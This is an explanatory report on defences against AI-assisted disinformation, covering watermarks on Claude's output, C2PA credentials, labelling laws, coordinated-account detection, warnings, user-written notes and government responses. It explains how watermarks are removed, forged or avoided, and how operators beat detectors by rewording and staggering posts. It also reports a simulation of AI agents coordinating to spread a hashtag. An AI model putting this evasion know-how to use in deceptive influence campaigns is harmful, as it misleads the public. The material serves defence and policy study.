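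*The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice on marking, said watermarking reduces quality only in very short texts. She was responding to critics, some of whom still argue that any influence on a model's word choices must make the text worse. She said the drafters had set a threshold of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, after talking to the major developers. Most social media posts and comments are shorter than that, so watermarks are better suited to articles on fake news sites than to posts by fake accounts.

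Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models whose text now carries the watermark, including versions of Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Influence operations have used models from these families. On six older models, the watermark may be unreliable if the customer changes certain settings.

A detected mark shows only that Claude probably handled the text at some point. Claude may have made up a false story or translated a reporter's accurate one. The translation would be marked throughout, because Claude chose every word. If Claude only corrected the grammar, it may have changed too few words for the mark to be detected. Failing to find a mark proves even less, since the text may be too short, too heavily edited or written by another company's model.

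The mark also contains no information about the user. This protects a dissident who writes with Claude's help, but a platform with 1,000 marked posts cannot tell from the marks whether one person requested them or 1,000 people did. Anthropic's account records might show this, so the mark is mainly useful as a reason for the platform to ask Anthropic.

Anthropic offers its detector to groups including regulators, the police, news organisations, fact-checkers and researchers, but not yet to the public. Caution is reasonable because an operator with unlimited access could keep revising a text until the detector no longer recognised it, but the restriction also makes outsiders dependent on the developer. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to determine without the key whether Claude's text was watermarked, but could not.

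### How much a watermark can withstand

Changing enough of a text's words removes a watermark that depends on word choice. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that the strict version of their scheme would survive an attacker who knew how it worked and changed 200 tokens in a text of 1,000. But Zhang and colleagues report that systematic rewording can remove such watermarks almost every time. Anthropic accepts that a complete rewrite will remove Claude's watermark.

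Researchers can tie a watermark to the meaning of sentences, which makes it harder to remove but takes more computing. Zhang and colleagues describe a trade-off among text quality, signal strength and resistance to editing, in which improving one usually weakens another. They also cite a proof that a watermark nobody can notice has to depend on a secret key. If the key leaks, outsiders can find the watermark and perhaps forge it.

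A mark that survives heavy editing is harder to lose than a fragile one, but easier to misuse. Someone can alter a harmless marked text until it says something outrageous, then point to the mark as proof that a particular company's model wrote it. A propagandist could similarly discredit a genuine document by making it look machine-made.

Images are easier to mark because a picture has millions of pixels in which to spread the signal. Zhang and colleagues report that Google had marked more than ten billion images with SynthID, and that some methods still work after cropping removes 90% of the picture. Video watermarks have to withstand more, including recompression, cutting and re-editing, and developers have not settled on one approach. Attackers can damage image marks too. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no watermark is safe from a determined attacker with full access to the model, which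 open-weight models give to anyone who downloads them.

Developers also lack a common watermarking standard. Each company's key detects only that company's watermarks, so a fact-checker who doesn't know which model produced a text would have to try one detector after another. A disinformation operator can avoid all of these detectors by using a model that adds no watermark.

### Signed records

Unlike a hidden signal, provenance metadata can be read by anyone. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which calls its records Content Credentials. When a camera or program creates or edits a file, it records facts such as which tool was used and what was changed. It then calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anybody alters the content, and signs the facts and the hash with a private key. A checker recalculates the hash and uses the matching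 public key to verify the signature.

A valid signature on a provenance record proves that the holder of the key made the statements in it and that nobody has changed the signed content since, but not that the statements are true. For example, a camera can sign a photograph of a screen showing a fake, and the record that the camera took the picture will be correct. Whoever checks the signature also has to decide whose keys to trust, since anyone can create a key and sign with it.

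Claude attaches Content Credentials to the PNG, JPEG and some other files it produces, and Anthropic provides a free tool for reading those credentials. Makers of cameras and photo-editing software use the same standard. Unlike a watermark, a credential can record a file's history in detail, and a human-made picture has practically no chance of acquiring a valid one by accident.

The standard's main weakness is that it stores the provenance record in the file's metadata, not in the image itself. Saving the file in another format or taking a screenshot can remove the record, leaving what looks like an ordinary file. Zhang and colleagues report that social media platforms routinely strip metadata when users upload files. A newspaper might therefore sign a photograph correctly without its social media readers ever knowing. The standard is probably much more common in the tools that create files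 than in the feeds where people see them.

Platforms can also keep a record but hide it behind a menu. In comments to Politico that Uuk summarises, Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge expects AI companies to need the platforms' help to make marks visible. He also cites evidence that people engage less with media once they know it is AI-generated, which gives platforms a commercial reason to delay labelling it.

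A watermark can survive a screenshot but carries little information. Pairing it with a credential, which carries plenty but is easily lost, covers some of the gaps, at least for pictures. When somebody copies text from a chatbot and pastes it into a post, there is no file to hold a credential, so only a watermark can be used.

### The laws that require marking

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers, the companies that supply generative systems, to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that software can recognise them. Deployers, the organisations that use these systems, must disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest. The European Commission notes an exception for text that a person has reviewed and for which somebody holds editorial responsibility.

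A newspaper that checks its AI-written drafts can publish them without a label. The operator of a fake newspaper might try to claim the same exception, though someone who invents reporters is unlikely to follow labelling rules anyway. The provider's duty to mark the output has no exception for edited news, so the text should still contain the watermark unless editing has removed it.

Systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking AI-generated content. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, reports that this grace period has ended and gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The duty is only days old for many widely used models, so it is too early to judge how well companies comply.

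A voluntary code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, sets out how to meet the requirements. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, it generally requires several layers of marking because no single technique is enough. Providers who sign it commit to using digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. They may also keep a log or "fingerprint" of what their systems produce, so that suspicious files can be compared with it later. The code does not name a metadata standard, but the IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, says that only C2PA meets the criteria.

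By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed some part of the code, according to the European Commission. Of these, 103 had signed the part for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI, the image company Midjourney and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list. A company that does not sign must still obey the law if it serves the EU market, and has to convince the authorities that its own methods are adequate.

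Anthropic watermarks Claude's text worldwide, not only in Europe, because it does not yet have a reliable way to limit the watermark to one region. An operator in Bangladesh or the Central African Republic who uses a current Claude model therefore gets watermarked text, although no European law applies to what that operator publishes.

China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025 and place more of the work on platforms. Providers must add a visible or audible label to many kinds of synthetic content, and a hidden label to the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden label and tell users when content is, or may be, synthetic. These platform duties address lost and hidden records more directly than the EU's provider rules do. However, they also give the authorities another means of control in a country where the state already supervises what people post.

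California's AI Transparency Act requires providers of generative systems with more than a million monthly users to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, offer users a visible label and supply a free detection tool. The Act doesn't cover text, so it would not affect a network of written news sites. A 2025 amendment moved the start of these duties to 2 August 2026 and added duties for other companies. Large platforms must make provenance data available to users from January 2027, and makers of cameras and phones must give users of new devices the option to embed such data in what they capture from 2028.

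### Who marks, and what a mark is good for

All these rules depend on the cooperation of whoever makes the content or supplies the model. Storm-1516 had an incentive to make its video of Talarico's supposed accuser with a tool that left no mark, or to remove the mark before posting. If most honest companies mark their output and propagandists don't, marks will mainly identify content from people who aren't trying to deceive anyone. Some viewers may even trust an unmarked fake more because they assume a fake would be labeled.

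The objection is strong, but it does not hold for every operator. Those who leave a model's refusal messages in their posts will often fail to remove a watermark they cannot see. Marking will probably catch the lazier operations while they use hosted models, though it will catch fewer as operators learn.

A more basic difficulty is that "synthetic" does not mean "false", as Zellers and colleagues had already noted about their detector. The rewritten news on LKM's sites would carry the same mark as an honest publisher's translation, while a genuine photograph with a false caption would carry no AI mark and might have a valid credential from the camera. Labelling laws can require publishers to disclose how something was made, but someone still has to find out whether it is true. Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, likewise thinks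 that the European rules can improve transparency and accountability but cannot alone deal with foreign interference and political division.

Supporters of provenance records can reply that the records are most useful for authenticating real content. An election office could sign its announcements, and a broadcaster could sign its footage. A propagandist can remove such a signature but cannot forge it without the key, so this use does not rely on the propagandist's cooperation. It would also reduce the liar's dividend, since a politician would struggle to dismiss footage as fake if a broadcaster's camera had signed it at the time of recording.

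The benefit of signing recordings depends on how many genuine ones are signed. Suppose that 90% of the recordings attributed to a ministry are genuine and that no fake has a valid signature. If the ministry signs 10% of its recordings, an unsigned one is still 89% likely to be genuine, so a missing signature is almost no evidence of fakery. If the ministry signs 99% of them, that likelihood falls to about 8%, and a missing signature becomes a good reason for suspicion. For this to work, platforms would have to stop stripping the signatures.

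Institutions can routinely sign their own announcements much more easily than the public can sign its recordings. Important recordings often come from a bystander's old phone or from an employee who is afraid to be identified, and these will continue to lack signatures. If audiences learn to distrust everything unsigned, such witnesses will be among the first to lose credibility.

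## Defences on platforms, in audiences and in government

Platforms can use account records against a disinformation operation even when they cannot tell whether a model wrote its posts. These records show when each account was created, where its owner logs in and which other accounts act at the same time.

### Finding accounts that behave too much alike

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, start from the assumption that genuine users act fairly independently of each other. A surprising lack of independence therefore suggests coordination. Their method has four steps:

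1. The investigator chooses a trace that accounts leave, such as the links they share, their pictures or their posting times, and drops accounts with too little activity to judge.
2. Software connects each account to its traces and gives less weight to traces that many people leave.
3. It compares the accounts in pairs, links those that are unusually similar and discards the weak links.
4. It groups the linked accounts into clusters, which a person then inspects.

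One common weight for step 2 is ln(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of accounts and *n* is the number that left the trace. Among 10,000 accounts, a news story that 5,000 of them shared gets a weight of 0.7, while an obscure page that ten of them shared gets 6.9. A simple measure for step 3 is the number of traces two accounts have in common divided by the number of different traces left by either account. If each account shared four links and three were the same, they shared five different links in total, so their similarity is 3/5, or 0.6.

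Pacheco and colleagues tried this on Twitter handles, which users can change, leaving the old ones for others to take. One cluster of six accounts passed seven handles among themselves, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, and appeared to be raising money from both sides. In another case, 23 accounts took the same handle within five days. Twitter banned the handle, but 21 of the accounts were still active when the researchers checked, and acting on the whole cluster would have removed them.

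Other tools look for accounts that retweet the same post, reply to the same post or publish similar text, as *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) explains. But *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) stresses that some coordinated patterns do not come from manipulation. For example, members of a trade union may all share the same link on the morning of a strike. Before removing a cluster, a platform needs evidence, such as a shared login, that the accounts are hiding who runs them.

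### When a model rewords every post

These detectors are hard to test because researchers rarely know for certain which accounts on a real network belong to an operation. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) avoids this problem by adding invented campaigns to a stored copy of real messages from up to 195 Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and Iran. An open-weight model wrote posts for five to 20 fake channels. Each channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus one or four that pushed a fictional claim. The table gives AUC scores, where guessing would score 0.5.

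| What the detector compares | Score against an easy campaign | Score after a simple change |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 if channels copy and paste | 0.36 to 0.53 if each channel rewords the text |
| Links | 1.00 if channels share a link | About chance if they leave it out |
| Posting times | 0.95 to 0.97 if they post within five minutes | 0.42 to 0.54 if they spread posts over six hours |
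| Similar words | 0.86 to 0.93 for reworded claims with distinctive names | 0.63 if there are only five channels |
| Similar meaning | 1.00 at four campaign posts a day | 0.87 to 0.94 at one vague post a day |

Rewording defeats only the first detector completely, but an operator can avoid the next two almost as easily. The detector that compares meaning held up much better, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. To stop large news channels from looking suspicious merely because they publish so much, it divides the number of matching posts by the channels' output:

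w = c ÷ √(n₁ × n₂)

Here *c* is the number of matching pairs of posts, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of posts by the two channels. Two news channels with 400 posts each and 40 matches score 0.1, while two small channels with 40 posts each and 20 matches score 0.5.

The good scores in the last row of the table are of little practical use. When the fake channels posted their claim once a day, an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one fake. In the hardest version, catching 80% of the fake channels meant also flagging 16.6% of the real ones. With ten fake channels and 195 real ones, that gives eight correct flags and about 32 false ones.

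The false alarms also affected some groups of channels more than others. In the hardest version, the detector flagged 30% of the "alternative geopolitics" channels but none of the Israeli ones. The word-matching detector flagged five of the eight Israeli channels during the war with Iran. Channels that relay the same news agencies resemble each other, so a detector tuned to catch quiet campaigns can penalise one political community more than another.

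These tests used only public messages from newly created channels. Platforms also have data on logins, devices and account age, which varied wording does not disguise. Shared hosting similarly exposed LKM's network of fake newsrooms. However, Chung and colleagues report that some operators now use compromised accounts that may be years old, which makes account age weaker evidence. They recommend looking for fake behaviour rather than fake accounts.

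Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, look for manipulation by measuring how much an account's behaviour changes. Their software records an account's actions as a string of letters (T for a post, r for a repost, p for a reply), cuts the string into sessions wherever the user paused for more than an hour, and compares each session with the next. Genuine users change moderately between sessions, while bots tend to repeat themselves almost exactly or change abruptly, perhaps because someone has given the account a new purpose.

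The tests compared this method with three older ones on 1,140 bots that used ChatGPT to promote scams and on 32 real influence campaigns from Twitter. The results are F1 scores, which are higher when a detector catches more of the accounts with fewer false alarms.

| Method | ChatGPT bots | Average of 32 campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Change in behaviour | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Posting times | 0.99 | 0.76 |
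| Reposting the same posts | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Using the same hashtags | 0.34 | 0.56 |

AI-written text did not hide the bots, because their operator had not varied when they posted or what they reposted. The results for behaviour change are less impressive than they look. In each test, the software had been trained on all the other accounts in the same campaign, so it was finding the rest of an operation that somebody had already partly exposed. Half of the accounts in each test were fake. At the reported accuracy, the method would wrongly flag roughly one genuine account in nine, so if only 1% of accounts were fake, about one flag in 13 would be correct.

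AI agents may coordinate in conspicuous ways unless someone tells them to hide it. Orlando and colleagues simulated ten operator agents and 40 ordinary users, and asked the operators to spread a hashtag. Telling the operators only who their teammates were made them repost each other's material in closer synchrony and write more alike, almost as much as when they held regular planning discussions. Detectors could look for these patterns, but the agents were not told to avoid detection, and someone running a real campaign would probably tell them to.

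### Proving that a user is a person

Platforms could instead limit how many accounts one operator can open. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) propose a digital credential that shows its holder is a real person without showing which person. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that somebody exists and gives them one credential. The holder's phone proves to a website that it holds a valid credential and creates a separate pseudonym for each site. The site can tell if someone uses the same credential twice but cannot learn the holder's name, and two sites cannot match their users by comparing records.

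This would make large networks more expensive. If a platform accepted credentials from two issuers and allowed one account for each, the 1,000 fake accounts in the Malaysian case would have needed credentials from at least 500 people. An operator could rent these for $500 a day if each person charged the dollar a day that the analyst Omar quoted for hired posters. A state could easily afford that, but a lone operator might not. The credential also does not show who writes the posts, so its holder could give the account to an AI agent.

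Adler and colleagues acknowledge that such a system could exclude people and concentrate power among the issuers, and recommend having several issuers. Someone without identity papers or a suitable phone might be unable to get a credential. Cryptography can keep a dissident's posts separate from their name, but a government that issues credentials could still refuse them one. Collecting biometric data to check for duplicates creates another privacy risk. In March 2024 Spain's data protection authority ordered Worldcoin, a company that issues proofs of personhood, to stop scanning irises there.

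These drawbacks are a good reason to keep the credential optional. A platform could give verified users' likes more weight in its ranking and still let everyone post. That would reduce the value of fake popularity without silencing anonymous users, although their posts would be harder to find.

### Warnings that interrupt

Platforms can also warn readers about content they leave up. Browser warnings about malicious websites were once easy to ignore, but security researchers improved them over about a decade of testing. In *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation* (2020), presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2021, Kaiser, Wei and colleagues tested whether the same designs work for disinformation.

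In the first experiment, 40 students looked up facts on Google. Half saw a small warning beside certain search results, and the other half saw a full-page warning after clicking one of those results. Each student encountered two warnings.

| | Warning beside the result | Full-page warning |
|---|---|---|
| Continued to the flagged page | 33 of 40 times | 18 of 40 times |
| Visited another source | 11 of 40 times | 23 of 40 times |

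Of the 20 students who saw the small warnings, 13 did not realise they were about disinformation. All 20 noticed the full-page version, although seven thought it was about a virus or another security threat.

The second experiment tested eight full-page designs on 238 people online. Participants visited a second source in 86% of searches with a warning, compared with 19% of those without one. The wording made no detectable difference, and a page with only the words "WARNING: This website is dangerous" worked about as well as one that explained the problem clearly. Kaiser and colleagues therefore suspect readers turned back largely because continuing was inconvenient. If so, a full-page warning steers people away without helping them judge the source, and it would work just as well on a page flagged by mistake.

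The 86% also overstates how well such a warning would work on a social network. Participants needed an answer to complete the task, so anyone who turned back had to open another result. The questions were about obscure local facts that few participants had strong feelings about, whereas a voter who clicks on a scandal about a politician they dislike may be more determined to continue. The experiments did not measure whether participants' beliefs became more accurate.

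### Labels that say "AI-generated"

Laws in the EU and China now require AI labels in many cases, but labelling content as AI-generated is a poor substitute for warning people that it is false. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, showed headlines to 4,976 people in the US and UK. The AI label made people rate headlines as less accurate and want to share them less, whether the headlines were true or false. The effect was about a third as large as that of a label reading "false". Participants apparently assumed that AI had written the whole article without supervision.

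A label may also fail to make an argument less persuasive. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about policy. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the messages still shifted their views by almost ten points on average, about as much as unlabelled messages did. The two studies are compatible, since a reader can doubt a headline because a machine wrote it and still find an argument convincing regardless of who made it.

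If platforms label only some content, readers may also trust the rest too much. Kaiser and colleagues cite an experiment in which fact-check warnings on some headlines made unmarked ones seem more accurate. Propagandists who avoid AI labels could benefit from the same effect.

### Notes written by users

X attaches corrections that its own users write, called Community Notes. Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the US in 2025 and adopted a similar system there. A simple vote would let the larger political camp decide which notes appear, so X looks for notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. Its published formula predicts a user's rating of a note as

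rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

where μ is the average rating, *i*ᵤ is how generous the user is, and *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint. X generally shows a note if *i*ₙ reaches about 0.4. Suppose that μ is 0.2, *i*ᵤ is zero and the two camps sit at +1 and −1. If both rate a note 1, its *i*ₙ is 0.8 and it appears. If one camp rates it 1 and the other 0, viewpoint explains the difference, *i*ₙ is only 0.3 and the note stays hidden.

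Community notes slow the spread of a post, but they usually arrive late. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that reposts fell by 46% once a note appeared, but by only about 12% over the whole life of a post, which implies that roughly three quarters of the reposts had happened before the note appeared. The requirement that opposing camps agree on a note also hides accurate notes on the most divisive claims, which propagandists often choose. Fake accounts could try to get a note approved by posing as members of both camps, so the system depends on finding coordinated accounts.

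### Fact-checks by chatbots

Chatbots respond in seconds, so they could solve the problem of delay, but only if readers use their answers well. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) tested this on 2,159 people in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*. ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but its fact-checks did not make participants significantly better overall at telling true headlines from false ones, whereas fact-checks by people did. Participants believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly called them false, and believed false headlines more when it said it was unsure about them.

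ChatGPT has improved since then, so it probably makes fewer of these mistakes on old stories. But even a new model has little information in the first hours of an invented scandal, as the answers about Talarico showed. Brandt, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, recommends that chatbots tell users when information is limited or thinly sourced. The experiment suggests developers should test the wording of such notices, since some readers may take "unsure" as encouragement.

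Longer conversations have produced better results. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 Americans talk to GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. Unlike people who see a short verdict under a post, the participants were paid to take part, and the model answered their own reasons one by one.

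### Warning people in advance

"Inoculation" teaches people to recognise a manipulation technique before they meet it, for instance by showing a harmless example of scapegoating and explaining the trick. It does not require anyone to check each new claim. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) tested this approach with short videos shown as advertisements on YouTube. When questioned within a day, viewers were about five percentage points more likely than a control group to identify the technique. Each view cost about five cents, so the campaign spent roughly a dollar for each additional correct answer.

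The effect of a lesson in resisting misinformation fades unless people remember it. In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) followed participants in five experiments. Texts and videos still had some effect after a month, the effect of games wore off sooner, and reminders helped. An election campaign lasts longer than a month, so organisers would have to repeat the lesson.

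Critics question whether inoculation makes people more accurate or merely more suspicious. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed several experiments with inoculation games and found that players called more headlines false, including true ones, but did not become better at telling true headlines from false ones. Loth and colleagues likewise found that suspicion and accuracy are hardly related, and suggest exercises that teach people when to distrust their own confidence. The videos may have less of this problem because they teach viewers to recognise a specific manipulation technique, but people who recognise scapegoating in a test may still accept it from a politician they favour.

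### The retreat of US agencies

Governments can collect intelligence that no platform or researcher has. Until 2025, several US offices worked on foreign influence, including an FBI task force, election staff at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Foreign Malign Influence Center under the Director of National Intelligence. They passed leads to platforms and sometimes publicly identified operations. When a fake video of someone destroying ballots in Pennsylvania appeared in October 2024, the FBI, CISA and the Director's office attributed it to Russia the next day.

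The Trump administration disbanded the FBI task force in February 2025 and put CISA staff who worked on election misinformation on leave. In April it closed the State Department's counter-disinformation office, which had replaced the Global Engagement Center after Congress let the center's mandate expire. In August it announced deep cuts to the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which Brandt once directed.

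The administration argued that these offices had become a means of censoring Americans. CISA had forwarded reports of false election posts to platforms in 2020, including posts by Americans, and the Global Engagement Center had funded an organisation that also rated American news sites as disinformation risks. A platform that depends on the government's goodwill may find it hard to ignore a polite request. The Supreme Court considered such requests in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) but found that the plaintiffs had not shown they were entitled to sue, so it did not settle when persuasion becomes unlawful pressure.

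This is a serious argument against officials asking platforms to remove citizens' lawful posts. It is less convincing as a reason to stop identifying foreign operations, since telling the public that a video came from Russia does not remove it. Congress or the administration could have banned such requests and kept the intelligence work.

CISA had clearly retreated from election security by the midterms of November 2026. In 2024 it had run a war room to exchange information with state and local officials, and had briefed reporters every few hours. In 2026 it was "largely absent", according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026). CBS News' *Trump zeroes in on election security* reports that the government has cut thousands of election-security workers. Clark and Mannix (2026), in *This cybersecurity agency is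 supposed to protect U.S. elections*, report that the president's 2027 budget would cut another $700 million from CISA and could lead to 900 more layoffs.

*Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes weaker cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners. Private companies still share technical indicators with each other, and Graphika and other researchers publicly linked the Talarico video to Storm-1516. But they can only work from what is visible online, while an intelligence agency may be able to intercept the orders behind a campaign. Nobody has measured how much the loss of these offices helped foreign operators, and the fake Pennsylvania video spread widely even with the old system in place.

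### Europe's rules and access to data

The EU has moved in the other direction. Its diplomatic service, the EEAS, runs an alert system that member states use to warn each other about foreign information manipulation and interference. The EEAS's March 2025 threat report covered 505 incidents and about 38,000 channels. The EU can also impose sanctions, and in 2022 it banned RT and Sputnik from broadcasting there. The ban restricts speech much more than attribution does, and mirror sites have partly defeated it.

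The Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess whether their services create risks to elections and public debate, reduce those risks and submit to independent audits. The Act does not make false statements illegal. Regulators examine whether a platform's system for managing these risks is reasonable, and can fine the platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Critics fear that platforms will remove lawful posts to avoid fines. In December 2025 the US State Department barred the former EU commissioner Thierry Breton and four European campaigners from the country, accusing them of pushing American platforms to censor.

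The DSA also gives researchers a legal route to platform data now that platforms have cut back voluntary access. Twitter ended free research access in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts, in 2024. Under the Act, researchers can ask platforms directly for public data. Since 29 October 2025, they have also been able to apply for internal data, such as records of what a platform recommended to users. A national regulator checks the researchers' independence, security and purpose, then sends the request to the platform, which has 15 days to object.

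Platforms have not always cooperated. On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Six weeks earlier it had preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok also made access too difficult. The right of access covers only research on risks in the EU, so a study of voters in Texas or Malaysia would not qualify by itself. Telegram has reported fewer than 45 million EU users, which would put it below the threshold. Antonakaki and Ioannidis point out that it also publishes no data on takedowns.

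Without such data, outsiders cannot check how many genuine accounts a platform removes by mistake, or how many people saw a false post before a note appeared. But wider access puts privacy at risk, since internal records can reveal what individuals read. The regulator's checks are slow partly because of this risk, so the system is better suited to studying past elections than to countering disinformation during a campaign.

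### Choosing among the defences

| Defence | Scale | Main cost | Typical mistake | Must anyone know whether AI made the content? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing clusters of accounts | Whole platform | Human review | Treats real supporters as fakes | No |
| Proof of personhood | Whole platform, if users accept it | Building and running the issuers | Shuts out people without papers | No |
| Full-page warnings | Few pages, or readers tire of them | Deciding what to flag | Steers readers away from a sound source | No |
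| AI labels | Very large, where marks survive | Marking and detection | Lowers belief in true content | Yes |
| Crowd-written notes | Limited by volunteers and agreement | Delay | Leaves a divisive falsehood without a note | No |
| Chatbot fact-checks | Very large | Computing, and errors on new claims | Calls a true story false | No |
| Inoculation | Millions of viewers | Advertising and reminders | Makes people doubt true reports | No |
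| Public attribution by government | A few major cases | Intelligence staff | Blames a foreign state for domestic speech | No |

Of the defences in the table, only AI labels depend on knowing how content was made, and they are among the weakest at making it less persuasive. Most of these defences therefore remain usable as models improve, though better models make cluster detection less accurate and could help fake users pass as genuine note-writers.

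The harm a mistake would do should influence a platform's choice of response as much as the error rate. If a detector produces eight correct flags and 32 false ones, the platform could not justify removing all 40 channels. It could instead ask each owner to confirm a phone number or explain who runs the channel, which would take an honest publisher a few minutes. An operator with 1,000 accounts would have to do it 1,000 times, and each answer would give the platform another detail to compare.
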